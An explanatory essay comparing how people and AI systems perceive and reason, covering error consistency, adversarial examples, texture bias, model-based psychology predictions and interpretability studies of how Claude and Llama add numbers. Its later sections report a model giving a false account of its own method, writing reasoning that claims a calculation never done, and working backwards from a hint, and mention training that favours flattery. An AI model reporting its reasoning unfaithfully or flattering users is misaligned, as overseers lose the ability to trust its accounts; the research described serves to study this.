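κ is hard to interpret when the two systems differ in accuracy. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, they would agree on 59% of the images by chance (57% both right, 2% both wrong). Even if the weaker system repeats every mistake of the stronger one, they can agree on at most 65%, so κ can't exceed 0.06 / 0.41, or about 0.15. A low κ may therefore reflect only the difference in accuracy.

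Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 1,280 deliberately confusing images. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had a κ of only 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual system, had 0.066. At the time, CORnet-S led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they match brain recordings and behaviour. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so the network ranked as most brain-like made much the same mistakes as a standard one.

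The κ between pairs of people is needed as a baseline, much like the noise ceiling in brain recordings. Two people presumably recognise a cat in much the same way, yet the κ between them is far below 1, partly because attention wanders and people guess. A high κ wouldn't prove that two systems use the same method, since different procedures can give identical results.

Later networks were much more accurate. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best networks beat people on most of the sets but still made different mistakes, although training on far more images often made the mistakes more similar. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit feedback in the brain, so the networks beat what people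 can do at a glance.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed these results and found that the gap between people and networks remained, but most differences between networks were too small to be reliable. In Brain-Score's ranking by error consistency, any of the top ten networks could have been second. People were closer to one another in accuracy than networks were to people, which would raise the human figure somewhat even if they all used the same method.

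### Adversarial examples and texture

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these adversarial examples, which many researchers had taken for a kind of malfunction, fool networks because the networks respond to patterns that really help to classify photographs but that people don't see.

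Suppose a faint stripe is 0.01 brighter than average in every photograph of a cat and 0.01 darker in every photograph of a dog. A network could use the stripe to tell cats from dogs perfectly. But darkening the stripe in a cat photograph by 0.02 would make it match a dog's, without changing the ears or whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern like this useful but non-robust. Ordinary training reinforces the use of any pattern that predicts the label, so it doesn't favour ears over stripes.

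Researchers made tiny changes to each image in a training set until an existing network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on these images still classified normal, correctly labelled photographs well. Only the tiny changes connected the training images with their labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

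This is some of the clearest evidence that a network can get the right answers in a way that people don't. But it doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no useful pattern. People can also make sense of some adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments with two kinds of adversarial image in which people agreed with the machine's label well above chance.

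People and networks also respond differently to patterns that anyone can see. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested both on images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Counting only answers that matched one of the two, people named the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 named it 22.1% of the time. The same network design reached 81% after training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The network's preference for texture therefore came largely from its training images, not from its design.

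Two papers have since criticised the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. The borrowed texture also filled the background, which gave the networks more texture than shape to work with. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the score because it gives the same shape preference to a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%.

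Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. They also cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but destroys the shapes of parts such as ears and wheels. A network that relied on texture should have done well on these pictures, but ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy, compared with 76% for people. With modern training, the same design kept 62%. The older networks did differ from people, but saying that they see texture and we see shape oversimplifies the difference.

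Newer models are also closer to people on the original test. In 2023 Google researchers reported a shape preference of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), models that answer questions about pictures mostly scored between 53% and 74%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models trained to generate pictures lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. But becoming more human-like on one test doesn't make a network more human-like in general. Among the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2021, those trained to resist adversarial examples had a stronger shape preference than nearly all the others, yet rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

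### Probable answers and believable conclusions

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that because language models are trained to predict text, they should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where this ought not to matter. One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that "dog" becomes "qbt". Anyone who decodes it letter by letter should manage a strange sentence about as well as an ordinary one. GPT-4 was correct 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

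McCoy's group repeated the test in 2024 with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI that writes out its working before it answers. It did far better, but the effect remained: it got 92% of the most probable answers right and 47% of the least probable. The model also tended to write more working when the answer was improbable. The length of the working could therefore be a useful measure for newer models, because a model that decodes every message correctly makes no errors to compare.

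In other tasks, language models have made the same kinds of mistakes as people. Consider the argument "All trees have roots. Oaks have roots. Therefore oaks are trees." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the same reasoning would make tulips trees. People more readily accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found the same tendency in several LLMs (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2024).

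Researchers also gave language models the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Most people choose the wrong cards. They do much better when the rule concerns something familiar, such as who is old enough to drink alcohol, although the logic is the same. The models also did better with realistic rules.

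People and LLMs both show content effects, but not necessarily for the same reason. A believable conclusion is usually also a more probable sentence, so an LLM's content effects might come from the sensitivity to probability that McCoy's group measured with ciphers. LLMs also learned from text written by people who show the same effects.

Two systems can also give very similar answers overall while responding differently to context. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. When people read some other text first, their ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, with bad sentences rated higher and good ones lower. Seeing a picture first had almost no such effect on people, but it moved the models' ratings towards the middle too. Lappin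 attributes this difference to people being able to ignore the picture, whereas a model processes it along with the sentence.

### Training a model to predict people

Researchers can train LLMs to behave more like people. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature*, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that they trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did.

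Critics objected when Binz's group called Centaur a model of human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested it outside the range of its training and reported that it could recall 256 digits, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same response. Centaur often still predicted what people had done under the original instructions, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the sequences of choices and may not have used the task description. These criticisms don't make its predictions less accurate, but they weaken the inference that it works the way people do. The same problem arises with models trained on brain recordings, because they too were trained to match human data.

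In a larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, many of the same researchers (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested which LLMs predict people best without such training. They collected almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people and scored each model by the probability it assigned to those responses. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images.

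The base version predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for images. Each is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. For instruction-trained Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people.

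The trained versions' top choices also matched people's responses less often, so the difference can't be only that these models always give the likeliest answer where people vary. Binz and colleagues found the largest gaps in language tasks and in reasoning. They suggest that training for correct answers removes habits of thought that a base model had picked up from human text, and note that human-like biases tend to disappear in newer models with more of this training. The trained models may therefore be less human-like partly because they get things right where people get them wrong. Telling the model the participant's age, nationality and so on made almost no difference.

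The loss isn't inevitable, because even on tasks outside its training set, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28. This result answers part of the criticism, but the figure comes from Centaur's own developers and doesn't address Bowers's objection about memory.

### Uneven ability and the conditions of the test

In people, abilities tend to go together. Somebody who can solve olympiad mathematics can usually tell a coherent story about a few pictures. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that LLMs reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet in a 2026 comparison that Lappin describes, five models wrote less coherent stories about film images than people recruited online and given the same instructions. On a combined score, the people got 0.50 and the best models 0.45. The models' stories were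 also much more predictable, with a perplexity between 3 and 4 by one model's measurement, compared with about 14 for the people's stories. None of the five is among the strongest models now. Some people mean this unevenness when they call LLMs alien.

The models' weak spots change quickly. Older programs for describing pictures often recognised an important object but failed to mention it, whereas *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found few such errors in recent models. A clearer example is ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles that ARC Prize used to test HRM. It is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%.

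On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The difference came from the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which doesn't favour any developer and which ARC Prize uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed for managing the text the model works from.

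Astra falls well short of people on the first score but matches them on the second. People remember earlier moves in a game without help, but an LLM has to work from the text it receives, so a harness that manages this text badly deprives the model of a memory every human player has. But a harness adapted to one model may do part of the work that the test was meant to measure. The standard score is therefore better for ranking models, while the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support. Even a score of 99.9% would not show that Astra works out the rules as people do.

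Older comparisons often tested people and machines under different conditions without anyone noticing. One test used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which the verb "holds" has to agree with "man". In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that transformers scored below chance on these sentences, while people generally did better. According to Lappin, Lampinen later noticed that the people had received instructions and the models had not. When the prompt included two example sentences, a 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences.

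The choice of test items can have a similar effect. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise them. At the last step, people's recognition rate dropped by 0.71 on average and the machines' by only 0.14. This looked like a basic difference between human and machine vision, but people's responses had determined where the cropping stopped. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a later study in which a machine chose the images, and there the network's recognition rate had a fairly large drop while people's fell only a little.

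### Reading in too much or too little

In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways of underrating a model. The first is to assume that a failure proves the ability is missing, when something else about the test may have caused it, as the lack of instructions did for the transformers. We usually allow for this with people, since a child who fails a spelling test because she couldn't hear the teacher may still be able to spell. The second is to dismiss a success because the model used a method that people don't.

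The opposite error is to infer a human mind from fluent output. LLMs learn from text in which people explain their beliefs, feelings and reasons, so they can produce such explanations whether or not anything similar happened inside them. Passing a test designed for people is also weaker evidence of a model's abilities than of a person's. Psychologists can use a short test on a child because they know much about how children's abilities are related, but they don't know this about a new model.

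Tests of whether a system can keep track of other people's beliefs have led to both errors. In a standard version, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the system has to say what she thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* reviews this research. GPT-4 matched people on published tests of this kind, but those tests had probably been in its training data, and it scored about ten percentage points lower than people on newly written ones. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that she expected chocolate, and Ullman concluded that LLMs probably don't represent beliefs at all.

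Pi and colleagues (2025) then looked at why models failed the altered tests. Many of the errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. The models had often failed to infer this from the word "transparent", which is a gap in knowledge about bags rather than beliefs. Their wrong answers on Ullman's version were therefore weak evidence that they lacked human-like understanding, just as his test had shown that a correct answer to the standard question was weak evidence that they had it. A model that passes both versions might be tracking what the person knows or relying on some regularity in the wording. To tell which, researchers have to examine what inside the model causes the answer.

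## Compare the mechanisms: how a language model reaches an answer

Researchers can look for the causes of an LLM's answer because its activations are numbers in a computer's memory. A program can read all of them and change any of them while the model runs, which nobody can do with a living brain. Researchers can therefore investigate the procedure a model follows, which is the second of Marr's three questions, and test a guess about one step by altering that step.

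### Reasons to expect different routes, or the same one

A child learning long addition is marked on the working as well as the answer, but pretraining scores a language model only on its output. When the text is "36 + 59 = 95", training makes "95" more probable by adjusting whatever weights affect it, whether they implement carrying, a memorised table or a method no teacher would think of. The training text also contains explanations of long addition, but learning from them makes the model better at writing explanations, and it may never use the method when it answers without writing out the steps.

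A transformer also has different limits from a person, who works through a sum one step at a time. It has only a fixed number of layers for each token, but each layer can do thousands of calculations at once. It is poorly suited to carrying, at least for long numbers, because each column depends on the column to its right.

In 2024, however, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argued that two systems that can both do a very hard task are likely to resemble each other, because the harder a task is, the fewer ways a system of a given size can do it. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, almost any arrangement of planks will cross a ditch, but nearly all bridges that span a kilometre of open water hang from cables.

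In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the idea into theorems about pairs of networks. They distinguish a weak match, in which a linear formula converts one network's activations into the other's, from a strong match, in which individual units correspond one to one apart from a change of scale. Most brain scores measure something like a weak match. Under their conditions, a weak match at two neighbouring layers implies a strong match at the earlier one. This is because a rectifier bends a unit's response where its total input crosses zero, and no linear formula can remove or move that bend. If the two networks still match after the rectifier, their bends must be in the same places. A weak match at the final layer also implies a match at all the earlier layers.

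How much this guarantees depends on what share of a layer's units the task needs. If the task needs at least 80 working units in a layer, and the layer has 100, then at least 80% of them must match. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 8%. The theorems are therefore strongest for networks with no spare units. They compare networks that have a similar series of layers.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable on hard tasks. They might be right about recognising objects, but a brain and a transformer don't have a similar series of layers, and an LLM has far more units than it needs to add two small numbers. Under the contravariance principle itself, we should expect an easy task to have several workable procedures, as with the decimal and binary tills, so someone has to examine the model to find out which one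 it uses.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in an LLM usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active units explains little. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) addresses this by training a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward parts using features. Features are active only occasionally and often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. The version for Claude had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate which features raised or lowered which others and draw the result as a diagram. Because the diagram describes the imitation, they check it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

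For 36 + 59, the diagram has two parallel paths. Features on one path respond to approximate size. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which activates one for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one for that combination, which activates one for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

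Claude's method has no step that corresponds to carrying. In long addition, we carry when the ones digits add up to more than nine. Claude doesn't need to, because its rough path estimates the sum from the whole of both numbers, including the ones digits. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would have been too low, because it is closer to 85 than to 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features active as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such guidance.

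The feature for 6 and 9 also became active in texts with no visible sum. One was a reference list that included a paper from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Claude had to predict the year. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the feature is used in addition and doesn't just respond to text that looks like a sum.

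Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also took Claude's attention patterns as given, so the diagrams don't explain why the model used information from one token's position when processing another.

### How Llama adds on circles

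Other models also seem to treat the size of a number separately from its last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found signals that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers in two small models, GPT-J and Phi-2. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that three mid-sized models add by rotating numbers like the hand of a clock. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues give the most detailed account in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

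Llama represents a number by its position on several circles. On the circle for 10, each step of 1 is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5. The full turn corresponds to the 1 a schoolchild would carry, and this circle doesn't record it.

The other circles are for 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle for 100, each step is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. In principle, this circle alone could identify any sum below 100, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away from 95, so a slight error could give one of them instead. On the circle for 2, odd and even numbers are on opposite sides, which separates 95 from both its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two units that deal with odd and even, some of the probability moved from the correct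 answer to the numbers on either side.

Those two units belong to a group of 28 in layer 18 that does most of the adding. The group makes up about 0.2% of the units in that layer's feed-forward network. Switching off these 28 units cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in the layer instead cut it only to 86%.

The same units also answer questions about the calendar, such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Llama also has a circle for the months, on which each month takes up 30°. Turning 180° from August would lead to February too, and before the study this seemed the natural method. But the circle doesn't reappear at the place where Llama forms its answer until layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 has done the sum.

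To test this, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama the prompt "6 + 8 =" and saved the part of its activity that carries the sum. They then asked it about a different month and replaced the corresponding activity with the saved values. Llama tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers month questions without intervention. In the reverse test, they saved the activity from "six months after August" and inserted it into an unrelated addition problem, and Llama tended to answer 14. The second result is more telling because 2 and 14 are the same place on a circle of twelve months. If Llama had been working on that circle, the saved activity would have been the same for both numbers.

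Across all the month questions, the inserted activity produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Numbers that differ by 100, such as 14 and 114, have the same position on every circle, because 100 steps around any of the circles lead back to the starting point.

This method can also show where a mistake occurs. Llama gets many month questions wrong, mostly those that run past December. For the questions it got wrong, the inserted activity still produced the correct sum 63% of the time (for example, 30 for twenty months after October). In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues don't yet know how Llama does that conversion.

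In a further experiment, the researchers moved the positions on the circles directly. For "four months after March" the sum is 7, and setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes worked across months, weekdays and hours, even though the researchers had located the circles using only ordinary sums. But they had to make the signal ten times its natural strength, so the experiment shows that later layers can use the circles, but not how much they normally rely on them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the study, calls the story compelling but incomplete for this reason. The experiments that copy activity from one prompt to another are better evidence, because the model itself produced the values they insert.

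### Unlike what?

Goodfire says a set of circles probably seems like "an alien solution". Whether it is alien depends on whether we compare it with the method children learn at school, what people can report about their own thinking, or what neurons do.

Neither model uses the school method, although Claude has memorised single-digit sums, as schoolchildren do, and Llama's circles fit the decimal notation it learned from us. But adults often don't use the school method in their heads either. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual people new sums in one of their languages. The participants were slower in the other language when they had to give exact answers, but not when they only had to pick the nearest approximate answer. Brain scans also showed different areas at work in the two tasks. People therefore seem to have one way of handling exact sums, which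 depends on language, and another for approximate size. In 1984 Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford found that people reject a false sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, and Llama's circle for 2 makes the same kind of check possible. These studies show that mixing approximate and exact methods is not in itself foreign to us, though they don't show that people get 95 by combining a rough size with an exact last digit.

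Claude's false account of its own method also has human parallels. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain such choices using general ideas about why anyone would choose something, without observing the real cause. Anthropic suggests something similar about Claude.

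The parallel has a limit, though. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that people do have insight into slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone who says they added 36 and 59 by carrying is usually right. People tend to be wrong about fast processes they can't observe, and for Claude the whole sum is such a process.

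A code based on remainders may not be alien at the level of neurons. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced places as a rat moves around, and the spacing differs between groups of cells. In 2008 Ila Fiete and colleagues modelled each group as recording the remainder when the rat's position is divided by the group's spacing. Suppose one group repeats every 30 cm and another every 50 cm. At 70 cm along a track, the first is 10 cm into its cycle and the second is 20 cm in. If the rat runs another 40 cm, each group adds 40 and drops any complete cycles, which gives 20 cm and 10 cm, the correct values for 110 cm. Neither group has to pass anything to the other. Together, the two groups can distinguish every position up to 150 cm, although neither can do so alone beyond 50 cm.

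Fiete's group emphasised that combining spacings lets grid cells cover a range far greater than any one spacing. Combining Llama's circles adds no range, because each smaller one fits a whole number of times into 100, but the extra circles seem to make its answers sharper. The grid-cell account is a theory about navigation in rodents and gives no evidence that people add numbers using circles. Still, rats may use a code similar to Llama's, so its use of remainders may not be enough to make its method alien.

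### Cities, rhymes and languages

Some other procedures that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude look much more familiar. They gave Claude the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Claude could have memorised this, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The diagram included both a two-step chain and a shortcut. The researchers then suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Changing the state should have made no difference if Claude had been relying on the shortcut alone.

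The researchers also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line that ended with "habit". In 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with that word 70% of the time. The added features also changed earlier words in the line. In a poem about moonlight, for example, Claude introduced a meadow to lead up to "green".

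Training on one token at a time can produce planning because a transformer's later positions draw on its earlier ones. If a change at the line break makes the rhyme easier to predict five words later, it reduces the prediction error, and training reinforces it. Claude may not plan every time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude hadn't planned the others or because their method missed the features.

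Claude also shares some of its processing between languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features across all three languages to represent smallness and opposites, and separate features then selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in all three languages. The substitution worked only at about four times the features' natural strength or more, so the warning about Llama's circles applies here too. English was still partly a default, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

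These similarities are real but fairly coarse. Anyone who hasn't memorised the answer to the Dallas question has to identify the state somehow, so the two-step chain reflects the structure of the problem more than whether Claude solves it as a person would. Planning a rhyme is more informative, because a rhyme can also be improvised. The diagrams show that the plan exists and has effects, but not that Claude finds candidates or chooses between them as a poet does.

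### What a model can put into words

Claude's mistaken account of its addition suggests that a model can report some of what happens inside it but not all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents evidence for such a division in newer Claude models. The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing happens in specialised circuits that work in parallel and out of awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited size, where all the other circuits can use it. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts such information with the brain activity that controls posture and breathing.

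For each token in the model's vocabulary, the Anthropic researchers calculated which pattern of activations tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this over a thousand texts to separate what the model is generally ready to say from what happened to follow in one text. Only about 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at any moment. The researchers call the possible combinations of so few patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how changes in each input affect each output. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

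One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In tests of such swaps on 50 questions of this type, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time.

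*J-Space* (2026), a mildly sceptical post on the Hugging Face website, asks what this adds to Anthropic's earlier claims about reading a model's mind. The spider test closely resembles the one about Dallas, but there is new evidence that the J-space matters for some tasks and not for others. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It could also still detect an inserted French sentence. The model evidently has more than one way of representing the language of a text, and uses the reportable one for questions but not for routine writing.

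The J-space predictably affects what a model says, because the researchers chose its patterns for their effect on words. They also tested whether it plays a role in silent reasoning, which they had not selected for. They took the activity that represents an unspoken step, such as "China" in a question about that country, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the inside part for another country's changed the answer to fit the new country in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was most of the activity, did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the J-space.

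This may help explain what happened with 36 + 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space one after another, so the intermediate results were in a form it could report. It may not have been able to report the paths that turned 4 and 17 into 21, just as most people know that 7 and 8 make 15 but can't say how they got the answer. Nobody has tested this directly, and the evidence about numbers is mixed. In another experiment, swaps of number words often failed, which could mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or that the method doesn't detect them well.

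Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop the brain theory. Dehaene and colleagues call the finding a landmark but list ways the J-space differs from a brain's workspace. In people, information enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, and the original draft hadn't shown this in Claude. Later analyses found something similar, with ambiguous evidence in early layers giving way to a single interpretation in later ones. People can also hold only three or four things in mind, compared with the 25 patterns, although many of the patterns overlap in meaning and seem to amount to about six ideas. The main remaining difference is that the brain's workspace depends on recurrence, loops of activity that a transformer lacks.

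Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study AI consciousness, are more cautious in the same collection. They accept that some of a model's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but these might reach the rest of the network by many unrelated mechanisms, in which case they wouldn't make up a workspace. The theory describes separate modules that compete to put information into the workspace, and the Anthropic paper says that a transformer has no obvious equivalent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the experiments on a model with public weights, so at least part of the result doesn't depend on Claude. The experiments have not established everything the name "global workspace" implies. The name also concerns how a model uses information rather than whether it has experiences.

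The method is also limited to representations that correspond to a token, so it would miss most ideas that take several words to express. It would also miss any ideas for which people have no concept, a possibility that Pierucci and colleagues raise.

### When the model writes out its working

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. These written steps are part of the computation, since later tokens depend on them, but they may not describe the rest of it accurately, so tracing is still useful. Anthropic compared three cases. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and features for the square root of 64 were active, so the text matched at least that part of the process. When the problem involved the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.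 When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and chose intermediate steps that led to it.

The first and second of these texts could look equally convincing to a reader. One way to tell them apart is to change a written step and let the model continue. If the answer changes to match the altered step, the model was using that step. If the answer stays the same, either the model corrected the altered step or the answer didn't depend on it, and only an experiment on the activations can show which.

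## Settle what "alien mind" means

Language models work unlike people in some ways and like them in others. Llama adds numbers by representing them on circles, and Claude explains a sum by a method it didn't use, but Claude also picks a rhyme before it writes the line, as a person might. People who call such systems alien usually mean one particular difference, and they don't always say which. They may mean that the system came about in a non-human way, that it is good and bad at unexpected things, that it uses concepts nobody has, or that it has goals no person would have. Others mean only that they study it as they would an unknown organism.

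Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. AlphaZero, a chess program from 2017, learned entirely from games against itself, so its origin is less human than any LLM's. Yet when Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined its activations, they found many ideas from chess textbooks, such as king safety. The "shoggoth" picture, in which a hidden agent plays the part of a helpful assistant, is a claim about goals, so supporting it requires evidence about goals.

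### Alien in origin

The best-known version of this claim comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. In his October 2025 essay "Animals vs Ghosts", he wrote that LLM developers are summoning ghosts, not building animals. By a ghost he meant a purely digital thing made by imitating what people have written. In "The space of minds", published that November, he listed the pressures that shaped each kind of intelligence.

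Animals evolved under pressure to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave them drives for power, status and reproduction, along with quick responses such as fear and disgust. Group life rewarded those that could tell friends from enemies and guess what others were thinking. An LLM, by contrast, gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement training then rewards it for working out what task it faces, and companies keep the versions that bring users back, which favours flattery. Karpathy adds that animals face pressure to be broadly competent, because a single failure can kill them. An LLM faces no comparable threat when it fails at a simple task such as counting the letters in "strawberry".

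The way developers build LLMs is documented, so there is little doubt that LLMs have a non-human origin. What follows from that is less clear. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution". In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way of learning, whereas pretraining gives a network knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, since a network that learns to predict text also develops general procedures, such as continuing a new pattern in its prompt. He also said that he keeps finding surprising analogies between LLMs and people, and compared what a model has in its weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago.

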